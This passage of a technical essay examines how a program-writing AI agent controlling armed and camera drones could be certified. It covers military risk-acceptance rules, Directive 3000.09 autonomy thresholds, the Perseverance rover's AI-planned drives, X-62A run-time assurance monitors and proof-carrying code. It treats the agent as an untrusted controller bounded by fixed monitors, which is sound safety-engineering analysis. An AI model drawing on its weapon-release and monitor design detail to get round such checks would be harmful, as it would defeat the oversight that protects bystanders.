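The standard doesn't prohibit a system whose code nobody has analyzed, but if the team can't finish the tasks for an index of 1, it must record a High risk. The program manager then decides, in writing, whether to pay for the missing work or ask someone to accept the risk formally. If the team completes the tasks, it uses the results to reassess the hazard, according to Smith's 2012 briefing, *MIL-STD-882E*.

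For the acceptance authorities, the standard refers to the department's acquisition instructions. These have long assigned the decisions by risk level:

| Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, for example a military service's top acquisition official |
| Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs |
| Medium or Low | The program manager |

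For High and Serious risks, a user representative whose position is equivalent to the acceptance authority's must also formally agree. All this must happen before the system exposes anyone to the hazard. Reducing the weapon drone's index from 1 to 2 would therefore also move the decision about unfinished work down one level, to the program executive officer.

There are good reasons to consider this route legitimate. A senior person who can be held responsible makes the decision, and the people who will use the weapon have a say. The assigned risk level is also pessimistic. The standard's risk matrix rates a catastrophic mishap as High if it will probably happen at some point in an item's life, Serious if it is unlikely but possible, and Medium if its chance is below about one in a million. A team that skips the code analysis therefore gets the same label as one that expects a fatal accident,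 which gives it a strong reason to do the analysis.

The program manager's choice makes sense when more money would complete the analysis, but the drone agent's team can't complete it at any budget, because an analyst can't read a program that the generator will write next month. "High" also isn't an estimate here, so the real chance of a mishap could be far lower or far higher than the label implies, and the executive can't tell which without the analysis.

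Risk acceptance applies to a recorded configuration of the system. If someone later finds a new hazard, or finds that a known one is worse than expected, an authority has to accept the revised risk. An acquisition executive cannot practically sign for each request, so the signature would have to cover every program the generator might write.

Whether that is reasonable depends on what the executive knows about the worst program. If the interlock and the release tool have been fully analyzed, the executive can know that no program can release a weapon outside the approved area, near friendly troops or without a person's confirmation. The executive can then weigh the remaining risk, which includes an attack on the wrong building inside that area. If nobody has analyzed those limits, the executive is accepting an unknown risk, which the procedure allows, and the procedure then works as a loophole.

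MIL-STD-882E also expects teams to eliminate a hazard if possible, and otherwise to reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, before anyone accepts what remains. For weapon release, engineers could do this by writing one fixed release procedure, analyzing every line, and letting the generator only propose a target. The unit would lose very little, because the flexibility of generated programs is useful for finding and watching things, not for the few steps that drop a weapon. An executive asked to accept generated code in the release procedure should find out why it needs to be there.

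### Rigor for AI functions

The Navy has tried to define rigor tasks for AI. In research funded by the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, Nagy and Sivapragasam start from the problem that code review and coverage measurements reveal little about a trained model, and that testing all of its inputs would take too long even for small systems. They conclude that completing the full rigor tasks "would likely be impossible" for an AI function that could cause a catastrophic mishap.

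Their objection is that the model is opaque. The drone agent poses a slightly different problem, because analysts could read its programs, but the agent writes them only after each request, too late for the safety analysis.

To study the gaps, the researchers invented a project in which an AI planner sends two robots to deliver hazardous packages. Delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic and, like the wrong-bridge problem, can happen even when every machine works properly. The researchers' main advice is to reduce the software's autonomy until better analysis methods exist.

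*Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) turned the work into documents that a contract can require. The developer must justify using AI instead of ordinary code, explain why the function needs its level of autonomy rather than a lower one, and document whether a person or conventional software can act as a guard. Nagy says developers should write ordinary code if they already know all the inputs and outputs, which is a strong argument for the fixed release procedure.

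His questions about training data are harder to apply. He asks where the data came from, whether it represents what the system will meet in service, and whether an independent party will review it. These are sensible questions for a model that recognizes vehicles, but a unit that buys a general language model from a supplier may get few answers.

Slides from the Naval Air Systems Command, NAVAIR (2021), describe expectations for AI in terms of a likelihood that the machine will succeed "most of the time". That suits a camera much better than a weapon. At the headquarters with 500 requests a day, a generator that was right 99.9% of the time would still get one wrong about every two days. (Estimating such failure rates from tests is a separate problem.)

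More recent joint guidance doesn't settle the matter. The Department of Defense's *UxS Precepts 2021* (2021), a safety guide for unmanned systems, has sections on "deterministic checkpoints" and safe machine learning. The guide is meant to support the services' safety reviews as well as safe design, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022). But DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar on Army aviation, still described policies and regulations as "lacking detailed guidance". A team with a program-writing agent would have to agree on the rigor tasks with its own safety reviewers.

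### What Directive 3000.09 adds for weapons

The armed drone must also comply with the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on January 25, 2023, and replaced a 2012 edition. A team should check for later amendments, since the department has been rewriting its rules on software and AI. The directive exempts unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't cover the drone that only points a camera, but it might cover a weapon system that uses the images.

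An autonomous weapon, as the directive defines it, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. With a program-writing agent, the difference can depend on a single program. If the operator marks one truck and asks the agent to strike it, the generator might write:

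```
truck = get_marked_target()
release(drone, truck)
```

If the operator types "Stop the trucks crossing the bridge", it might write:

```
for truck in find("truck", near=bridge):
    release(drone, truck)
```

In the first program, the operator has selected the target. In the second, the software selects each truck, and under the directive a general class of targets doesn't count as a specific group. The same drone could therefore be a semi-autonomous weapon for one request and an autonomous weapon for the next, depending on how somebody phrases each request.

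This matters because most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include some supervised weapons for local defense. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" as an autonomous one. The team could argue that nobody intended the second program, but that argument is weak if the system can run it. It would be much safer to build the `release` tool so that it accepts only a target that an operator has marked, whatever target the program passes to it.

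Both kinds of weapon need rigorous verification and realistic testing, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". After the initial operational tests, further changes must go through suitable verification and testing to show that they haven't weakened critical safety features. The department's director of operational testing can require more:

- additional tests for each new or revised operating state of the system
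- new operational tests of the whole system if a change affects how it can move from one state to another

These rules raise the question of whether a generated program is a change or an input. The enforcement layer could help answer it. Fixed software might define six states (waiting, flying, observing, awaiting a release decision, released and returning) and limit the moves between them, so that no program could go from flying to released without a decision. A new program would then add no states or moves, and the team could reasonably argue that it doesn't trigger a retest. However, the directive defines an operating state as any "variable or vector" that reflects the system's status, which could include the variables inside a program. The team should agree on the list of states with the testers before fielding the system.

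Replacing the generator is more clearly a change, and it could have larger consequences than under the cybersecurity rules, where a new model typically needs no new authorization. A weapon that went through senior review must be reviewed again, both before development and before fielding, if its algorithms change substantially in a way the original approval doesn't cover. The officials must also see evidence that the unit can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Even if an agent's standing instructions take only a minute to edit, the team would also have to test each edit.

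In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the verification and testing rules. The directive also has no equivalent of the MIL-STD-882E provision that lets an official accept the risk from unfinished analysis. So even if an acquisition executive accepts the risk from the missing code analysis, the team must still test the weapon.

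## Spacecraft commands: new instructions checked before each upload

Spacecraft operators had to decide how to treat new instructions long before language models could write them. Engineers verify a spacecraft's flight software before launch. Operators then send new commands for years without certifying the software again, but they check each set of commands before uploading it. In the terms of the drone example, they treat the commands as inputs.

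The Perseverance Mars rover's robotics team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) writes hundreds or thousands of commands for nearly every sol (Martian day), according to Verma, Maimone and colleagues in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (2023). In December 2025, a language model planned the routes for two of the rover's drives.

### From a day's plan to an upload

NASA's independent software reviewers gave the Perseverance mission their "Go" in June 2020, the month before launch, according to SpaceNews. A day's commands get a few hours of checking, but changes to the flight software still take much longer. JPL began testing a new onboard scheduler in October 2021, and the software took over the rover's schedule only on October 5, 2023 (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*).

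The people who write those commands, called rover planners, usually click waypoints on a 3D map of the terrain instead of typing. A macro (a template with blanks for values such as distance and heading) turns each waypoint into a block of commands. Experts review and approve the macros beforehand, according to *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022). The macros' developers also make sure that the commands obey the mission's flight rules, which are meant to prevent faults and unsafe behavior. For example, the rover may not point one of its arm cameras above the horizon while the dust cover is open, because dust could settle on the lens. Planners also draw keep-out zones around hazards that the rover can't recognize from the shape of the ground.

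Software then checks the commands for errors, and a simulator called SSim runs them using the rover's actual flight software. SSim starts from the settings the rover last reported and a map of the terrain, and it shows the planners where the rover would go. The team runs about 60 simulations per planning day, averaging about 20 seconds each. Planners for the rovers that landed in 2004 could already rehearse with real flight code, according to NASA's summary of the *Rover Sequencing and Visualization Program*.

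According to *Command Errors*, an undated explainer on a personal project site, a computer can easily confirm that a command exists, that its values are in range and that the mission has approved it for use. But no fixed set of checks can confirm that a file of commands does what its author intended, so the author has to watch it run somewhere a mistake is harmless. The drone operator who meant the rail bridge would need to test the new control program the same way.

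People also review the result. In the first months of the mission, planners read every command the macros generated, though the team expected to review only the choices made on the map later on. The tools had to fit a five-hour planning timeline, according to JPL's *Robot Sequencing and Visualization Platform (RSVP)*. Kivrak, a student collaborator on the mission, says the day lasts about six hours and that near the end the team locks the plan and reviews it once more. Planners train half-time for about a year before they are certified.

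After the upload, the rover drives unsupervised, so its flight software checks for dozens of possible faults eight times a second while it moves. Planners adjust several of the limits for each drive. On sol 548 they allowed the wheels to slip by at most 60%. The rover measured 65.5% on a sand ripple and stopped after 20 of a planned 200 meters. It had crossed the same spot four months earlier with much less slip. *Learning to Drive on Mars*, a 2026 paper that uses the rover's driving data, notes that planning from the shape of the terrain doesn't fully capture slippage. In this case the onboard limit caught slippage that the planning had missed. The team got the rover across a week later, on its third attempt, with higher limits.

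### The drives that a language model planned

The two drives planned by Anthropic's AI model, Claude, took place on December 8 and 10, 2025. Neither JPL nor Anthropic says which version of Claude planned them, but a military baseline would have to include it.

According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the AI analyzed orbital images of Mars and data on the terrain's slope. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Human planners normally do this work, usually placing waypoints no more than 100 meters apart.

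Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-meter segments into a path, reviewed the path for flaws and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a special-purpose language originally developed for the 2004 rovers. The commands were therefore instructions for existing flight software, which Claude did not change.

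The engineers ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, to make sure they were compatible with the flight software. JPL says this verified over 500,000 telemetry variables, values that describe the rover's state. Anthropic says the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route, and that the mission uses it every day. The simulator sounds like SSim, although neither account names it. The number of variables shows how detailed the simulation was, but not how accurate. The drive on sol 548 suggests that a simulator can track every motor and still be wrong about the sand.

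JPL says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", but people changed it afterwards. Anthropic calls the changes minor and gives one example. The rover's own cameras showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers split the route there more precisely than Claude had. Anthropic says Claude hadn't seen the rover's images, but JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. If Anthropic is right, the reviewers improved the plan because they had information that Claude lacked, and reviewing the orbital images again might not have helped.

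| Date | Sol | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| December 8, 2025 | 1,707 | 210 meters (689 feet) |
| December 10, 2025 | 1,709 | 246 meters (807 feet) |

JPL's distances add up to 456 meters, which Anthropic describes as approximately 400. The second drive took two and a half hours.

Claude's route planning was only part of the reason the rover arrived safely. Perseverance's own navigation system, AutoNav, steers around obstacles between waypoints, so a slightly misplaced waypoint need not send the rover into a boulder. Two drives are also a small sample, and neither account compares Claude's routes with routes a person planned for the same ground. JPL's engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time, according to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. Ten months later, JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still described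 the rover as driving between waypoints that planners on Earth select.

Even so, the drives are a precedent for the drone agent. Neither account mentions certification of the language model. JPL accepted the model's commands after simulating and reviewing them, and the vehicle could stop itself if the plan was wrong.

### Commands and limits for the drone

A restricted command language is the easiest part to copy. The drone agent's eight tools already work like a small command dictionary, and an admission check can confirm that each call exists and has values in range. The unit could also copy JPL's use of fuzzing to find weaknesses in the software that receives commands. In fuzzing, a program generates random command sequences and runs them through the simulator. JPL found tens of fatal bugs in its flight software this way, which the team could fix before they caused trouble on Mars. The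 same method would show whether the drone's interpreter and tools withstand unusual programs, including ones the generator has never written, but not whether a well-formed program watches the right bridge.

The drone's limits have to stay in the enforcement layer, where the generated program can't change them. The drone agent should not copy the rover's approach, in which the commands for a drive can also change the limits that stop the rover. That is acceptable on Mars when trained planners choose the values and colleagues review them. If a generated program could do this, one bad line could both send the drone somewhere dangerous and switch off the protection.

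New capabilities also get a trial before normal use. When JPL introduced the rover's camera-based position tracking, the team first ran it without using its results. It tested AutoNav on ground without obstacles and then had it steer around a large rock, with limits tight enough to stop the rover if its front wheels started to climb. A drone unit could introduce a new tool or generator in the same way, first letting it write programs that nobody runs and then running a few on drones over an empty training area.

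### Seconds instead of hours

Rover planners have hours to check commands because they usually get at most one chance per sol to send them, but a drone operator may want to launch within seconds. Simulation can fit into this shorter time more easily than human review. If simulating a drone flight also took 20 seconds, the headquarters with 500 requests a day would need less than three hours of computing, and few surveillance flights would suffer from the delay.

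The operator could then look at the simulated route on a map. This would be more useful than eight lines of Python, because the map would show which drone was going and which bridge it would watch. If the simulation continued past the end of the program, it would also show that neither bridge program brings the drone home. But a glance at a map can't replace hours of work by trained planners, especially if the operator has no second source of images to compare it with. (Having people read every program would require the staff described earlier.)

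Automatic warnings can make a hurried review worse. *Command Errors* describes how operators of Curiosity, an older Mars rover, had become used to false warnings that their commands were for the wrong version of the flight software. When the mission did change versions, the same warnings became true. A drone operator who sees a harmless warning on every flight will probably also dismiss a warning about a real problem.

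The situation can also change between the simulation and the flight. Only one team commands Perseverance, but with drones, a second operator might take drone 4 while the first is looking at the map. The program would then call `list_drones` again and pick a different aircraft, whose flight nobody had simulated. To prevent this, the system could reserve the drone and fix the route before the simulation, and require a new simulation if either changed.

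Some tasks leave no time for these checks. In *DrivingBench* (2026), Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler had four AI models drive a real Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of cones. The car could keep moving while a model worked out its next command. Each model had up to three attempts. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past half the course. The models steered the car directly instead of writing a program for someone to check, so the result is weak evidence of how well they plan routes. But it does show that a system that can't pause before acting loses the chance to have its commands checked.

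### Enemies and bystanders

A rover can run into unexpected sand, but a drone near the bridge might also face people who adapt to its safety rules. They could jam its navigation signal, set up a decoy or tamper with the patrol report that supplies the coordinates. The safety limits would still protect the aircraft, but an enemy who learned that drones turn back when something blocks their path could end the mission with a few balloons.

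A technique used on Mars would help drones cope with jamming. As the Perseverance rover drives and its position becomes less certain, its software automatically enlarges the keep-out zones. A drone that lost its satellite signal could enlarge the no-fly box in the same way. This wouldn't help against a convincing false signal, because the drone's software would calculate a wrong position and treat it as accurate.

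A simulator also can't predict what people will do. It can estimate the drone's path and battery use, but not whether a crowd will gather on the bridge or a friendly patrol will arrive early. For an hour of filming, this matters little. For a weapon release, a simulation from before takeoff says almost nothing about who will be near the target when the drone arrives. The release tool has to check current information at that moment, and a person still has to decide. (A formal proof, which the section on machine-checked programs covers, has a similar limit, because it holds only if its assumptions about the world do.)

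### When stopping is not safe

Perseverance's protection works because a stopped rover is usually safe. If a fault ends a drive, the software blocks further driving commands, and the team can spend the next day working out what happened. The mission can therefore tolerate a fairly high failure rate. In a 2023 count by Verma and colleagues, 15 of 169 drives, or about one in eleven, ended with an unexpected fault. A drone unit could hardly accept that rate if each fault meant an emergency landing near an enemy.

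A winged drone can't stop in the air, and one that hovers uses up its battery. Landing isn't always a solution either. Ingenuity, the small helicopter that Perseverance carried to Mars, couldn't avoid hazards as it landed, so people on Earth had to choose a suitable landing area before each flight.

Even the rover once had to keep moving. After it lowered Ingenuity to the ground, it had to drive off within 26 hours so that the helicopter could charge its batteries and survive the Martian night. Verma and colleagues report that, for this five-meter drive, the planners turned off limits on the rover's heading and on some suspension angles, which could have caused a false alarm on flat ground, and added commands to clear certain faults and try again. The planners left on the checks for failures that could endanger the rover.

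The drone agent would need this kind of planning for every flight. Near its base, the safest response to a fault might be to land. Over the bridge, it might be to fly home by a route that avoids the no-fly box. If the battery is low, it might be to fly to the nearest already approved landing site. Engineers can write and test these responses in advance as part of the enforcement layer, so they don't depend on the generated program. Each response also needs a battery reserve, which the `observe` tool would have to protect by ending the hour early if necessary.

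## The X-62A test aircraft: changing code inside fixed flight limits

In December 2022, engineers at Edwards Air Force Base in California let machine-learning software fly a modified F-16 fighter, the X-62A. Over the following months they rewrote the software repeatedly between flights, without certifying each new version. They could do this because older, well-tested equipment on the jet switched off the software whenever the aircraft came too close to a flight limit. A drone could carry similar equipment to take over from a generated program.

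### What the team changed and what it left alone

The Air Force Test Pilot School owns the X-62A, a two-seat jet also known as VISTA. The jet has flown since the 1990s, and engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft, such as a business jet. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used it for a dogfighting program called Air Combat Evolution. Four developers' agents flew the jet in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). These agents were trained controllers that chose the jet's maneuvers but did not write programs. Engineers made the changes to the code.

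In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in an Air Force release, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The release also says the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across a total of 21 test flights. That is nearly 5,000 lines per flight, although the count may include repeated edits to the same line. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports 21 missions before the dogfights, so the total number of flights may be higher.

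AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reports that in the first 12 flights engineers swapped one agent for another in minutes, and could update an agent and fly it again within hours. An AFRL official credited the jet's "safety trips" for this speed.

These trips date from the late 1990s and monitor over 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*, an older briefing from the USAF Test Pilot School, lists one pair of limits as +6.8 and -2.44 g, where 1 g is the normal pull of gravity. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the team did not change the trips when AI was introduced, which he called "hugely important".

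The protection is also separate from the software under test. Calspan, which supplies the jet's simulation system, explains in *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022) that the system runs alongside the original flight control computer and doesn't replace it. When the experimental system disengages, the jet flies like an ordinary F-16 again.

The safety pilot sits in the back seat and can switch off the experimental systems at any time. Only three people were qualified for the job in late 2022, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023). Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights. That record is encouraging, but it covers only a couple of weeks of flying by agents that had already passed many simulations.

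### Permission to experiment

Public accounts describe checks on the aircraft and on how the team used it, but no separate airworthiness certificate for each version of an agent. In the fall of 2022, the Air Force flew the upgraded jet to confirm that the F-16's own controls still worked and that the new systems hadn't broken the automatic disengagement. Agents had to be routinely safe in simulation before they flew. Gray says every test had a "low risk" rating, meaning no more risk than flying an F-16 normally.

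A low rating also depends on where and when the jet flies. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a proposed test in which a neural network would fly in formation with a crewed aircraft. The analysis assumes daylight, clear weather, enough altitude to rule out hitting the ground, and no other traffic nearby except a photo plane. If another aircraft approached, the safety pilot would take over. The paper describes its analysis as a subset of what an operational system would need. A drone near a defended bridge would have neither these advantages nor a pilot on board.

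The X-62A's clearance therefore covered experiments, not operational use of the agents. In April 2024, after the dogfights, the school's commandant, Col. James Valpiani, said there was no pathway to flight certification for aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

### Controller, monitor and backup

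The general method behind the safety trips is run-time assurance. It has three parts:

- an untrusted controller, which normally flies the aircraft and can be any software at all
- a trusted monitor, which checks measurements such as position, speed and altitude
- a trusted backup, usually a simple maneuver such as leveling the wings and pulling up

The monitor lets the untrusted controller fly only while the backup could still take over and keep the aircraft within its limits. It gives control to the backup at the last moment when this is still possible.

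An aircraft can be within its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum permitted distance from its leader but is closing too fast to avoid a collision. Engineers therefore define a safe set, which contains every combination of position, speed and other variables from which the backup can keep the aircraft within all its limits from then on.

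Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a way to test this in flight. A computer predicts what would happen if the backup took over immediately and flew for T seconds. It then calculates a safety score:

```
score = min( smallest margin to any limit during the T seconds,
             margin inside a holdable condition at the end )
```

A holdable condition is one the backup can maintain indefinitely, such as level flight away from every boundary. The final condition matters because a maneuver that stays within the limits for ten seconds could still end in a dive. If the score is zero or more, the aircraft is in the safe set.

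None of this requires anyone to read the controller's code, so it doesn't matter whether engineers changed five lines or 100,000. Engineers need evidence about the monitor, the backup, the sensors and the switch between them, all of which exist before approval. For the drone agent, the generated program would be the untrusted controller, and the other parts would belong to the enforcement layer.

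### How early the monitor must act

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 meters per second toward an altitude floor. The backup can accelerate it upward at 40 m/s² until the descent stops. The height it loses during the recovery is the square of its speed divided by twice the acceleration:

```
100² / (2 × 40) = 125 meters
```

If half a second passes between the measurement and the start of the recovery, the aircraft falls another 50 meters. The monitor must therefore act 175 meters above the floor. The table shows how this height changes if one value changes.

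| Case | Lost during delay | Lost during recovery | Monitor acts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 m | 125 m | 175 m |
| Descent at 150 m/s | 75 m | 281 m | 356 m |
| Delay of one second | 100 m | 125 m | 225 m |
| Recovery at 20 m/s² | 50 m | 250 m | 300 m |

Speed matters most, because a descent that is 50% faster needs about twice the height.

The 175-meter figure also depends on the descent rate staying at 100 m/s during the half-second delay. But the untrusted controller is still flying the aircraft then and could push the nose down. If it added 10 m/s² of downward acceleration, the aircraft would need about 189 meters and descend 14 meters below the floor. Engineers therefore have to allow for the worst command the controller could give while it still has control.

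The limits also affect one another, which testing each one separately would miss. Accelerating upward at 40 m/s² puts a load of about 5 g on the aircraft, including 1 g from gravity. If a second limit holds the load to 4 g, the aircraft can accelerate upward at only about 29 m/s², so the monitor has to act at about 220 meters.

### Trying to break the limits in flight

An abrupt switch can be alarming. Gray says that after a safety trip, things still seem to be going wrong at first "but then they slowly get better". Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler system called Guardrails, which mixes the backup's commands with the pilot's. The backup's share is e<sup>-βs</sup>, where s is the safety score and β is a number the engineers choose. The backup has full control at the edge of the safe set, where s is zero, and almost none well inside it. If it has half the control at one score, it has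 a quarter at twice that score.

The researchers tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024, with 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot tried to break the limits, which were an altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, a load between 0.2 and 4 g, and a geofence (an invisible boundary). The backup maneuver was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The researchers report success on all 14 points, and the jet never crossed the geofence or the altitude limits. But the load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the system limited only the commanded load and the jet overshot the command.

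A pilot trying to break the rules is a good test of a monitor, and perhaps a harsher one than an agent that isn't trying to break them. But software might give commands that no pilot would think of. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) ran a neural network under a similar monitor, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

The guarantee also depends on how accurate the prediction is. The Guardrails calculation treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. That was accurate enough at high altitude over the desert, but a small drone in gusts would need wider margins. The team would have to measure how far real flights deviate from the prediction, and repeat the measurements if a heavier camera changed how the drone handled.

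### The cost of stepping in too soon

In the descent example, the untrusted controller might have been set to start the same pull-up at 135 meters, with ten meters to spare. The monitor has no information about that later pull-up, so it takes over at 175 meters even though nothing would have gone wrong. An unnecessary takeover wastes a few minutes on a test range, but in service it could make the aircraft lose sight of a vehicle or break off an escape from a missile.

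The backup controller also sometimes intervened early, when the jet was still relatively far from the altitude floor. If the pilot kept pushing toward the floor, the jet bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more control near the limit would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

A good monitor can let the drone fly closer to the no-fly box by adjusting the buffer to the drone's speed. Suppose the bridge is 30 meters outside the box and the drone can hover. At 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s², the drone needs 40 meters to stop, plus 10 meters for a half-second delay. A fixed 50-meter buffer would therefore keep it away from the bridge. A monitor that used the actual speed would let it approach at 5 m/s, when it needs only 5 meters. Earlier work by Singletary and colleagues supports this method, since their small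 four-rotor drone stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a geofence. A winged drone can't brake to a hover, so it would need room to turn.

The unit also needs a rule for what happens after an intervention. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish monitors that can return control quickly from "latched" ones, which keep it until some condition is met. If a generated program keeps steering toward the no-fly box, returning control each time would drain the battery. A latched monitor would avoid that, but a single intervention triggered by a gust of wind could end the mission. The drone's designers might allow two or three interventions before sending the drone home.

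### ASTM F3269 and military airworthiness

The standards body ASTM publishes a standard for run-time assurance, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), was meant to help applicants show a civil aviation authority that an unmanned aircraft would stay acceptably safe. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is no longer limited to unmanned aircraft.

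ASTM presents the method as an alternative to "design-time assurance", the kind of evidence that DO-178C calls for before a flight. The standard covers how to set the safe boundaries and what the monitor and the other parts must do. Those parts still have to meet design assurance requirements, so the conventional work moves from the untrusted function to the software that guards it. Staff from the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center helped write a paper on the standard's revision (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues). Their involvement gives the approach some weight, but a manufacturer still needs its own certification authority to accept the method for a particular aircraft.

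Military aircraft have separate criteria, in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. In October 2022, weeks before the first AI flights, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center issued an advisory on software that learns its behavior, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022). The advisory applies to every aircraft the Air Force owns, leases or operates. The Center warns that the usual tests and analysis may not be enough for such software, which typically does not meet all the verification expectations in the handbook's section on computers and software.

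The Center doesn't forbid learning software, but a program office that wants it to support a safety-critical function may need a special architecture, tailored criteria, and tailored ways of meeting them. The Center recommends involving its specialists early. The advisory doesn't mention run-time assurance, but a trusted monitor is an obvious candidate for the architecture.

A team could go further and argue that the drone agent's generator doesn't support any safety-critical function, because the monitor performs all of them. As with user-modifiable software under DO-178C, this argument is sound only if the monitor protects against every way a program could make the aircraft endanger people.

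### Steps toward service

The Air Force already trusts a system of this kind to overrule human pilots. When the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits it with saving lives. If the system fails to act, the pilot may still notice the danger. An unmanned aircraft flown by an AI agent would have only its automatic protections, unless someone on the ground could intervene in time.

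The X-62A is still a test aircraft. In the fall of 2025, a project called Have Remy flew at least five agents that tried to dodge simulated missiles, according to Aerospace America. One agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, which made the crew float out of their seats. In April 2026, the school tested an outside supplier's agent, along with "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within limits that users set, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

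The tests are also becoming more realistic. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticized the X-62A for lacking real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. The April 2026 campaign addressed the lack of sensors by using a live infrared sensor to guide 27 intercepts of a real jet, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors, AI agents*.

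The Air Force is modifying six more F-16s under a program called VENOM to develop ideas for its future combat drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*. This work is closer to operational use, but no public account describes the X-62A's agents being approved for operational service.

### Harm that a flight monitor can't measure

Run-time assurance works when engineers can express the harm as a physical state that sensors can measure and a maneuver can prevent. The no-fly box meets this condition because the monitor can compare the drone's position and speed with the edge of the box and turn the drone away in time, provided the coordinates are right.

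A drone that circles the rail bridge instead of the road bridge can have the same altitude, speed and battery reserve, so its safety score is just as good. In the Have Remy flights, crews took over if an agent exceeded its safety parameters, but a mission could also fail because a simulated missile hit the jet while it was well within those parameters.

A maneuver can't undo sending images to the wrong people, and the list of approved recipients doesn't specify which of them should receive these images. A maneuver can't undo a weapon release either, so a monitor can only prevent one, using what it can measure beforehand.

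A unit can sometimes make the operator's intent measurable. Before takeoff, the operator could draw a circle around the intended bridge on a map, and the enforcement layer could keep the camera from pointing anywhere else. That would catch a program that chose the rail bridge a kilometer away. It wouldn't help if the operator circled the wrong bridge, or if the two bridges stood side by side.

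## Programs checked by machine before they run

A flight monitor can't undo some actions, such as sending images, so programs that take those actions have to be checked before they run. An admission check is fixed software that reads each generated program and either passes it to the interpreter or rejects it. Certifiers would then examine one checker instead of thousands of programs.

### Proof-carrying code

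In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, a way to check a program by machine before it runs. The producer attaches a mathematical proof that the program obeys the receiver's safety rules. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a paper on reviewing the work of coding agents, describes the principle as checking the producer's evidence instead of trusting the producer.

The receiver's software first uses the program to compute a logical formula that is true only if the program follows the rules. It then checks, step by step, that the attached proof establishes that formula. This check is mechanical, even though finding a proof can take ingenuity. If someone alters the program on the way, the formula changes too. Either the old proof fails the check, or it establishes the new formula and the altered program also follows the rules. Necula and Lee's main example was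 packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system and pick out network traffic for an application.

The method suits a language model because it does not require trusting the program's producer. In a 2026 talk, *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls*, the computer scientist Erik Meijer argues that agents should submit plans with machine-checkable safety proofs before acting. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the model proposes each action and a small conventional program checks the conditions before and after it.

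Language models can write some of these proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, with human guidance, developed a substantial proof over about 96 hours. That is far too slow for a drone request, but the compiler proof was much harder than any proof needed for a program of eight tool calls. For programs that short, the checker itself can search for the proof.

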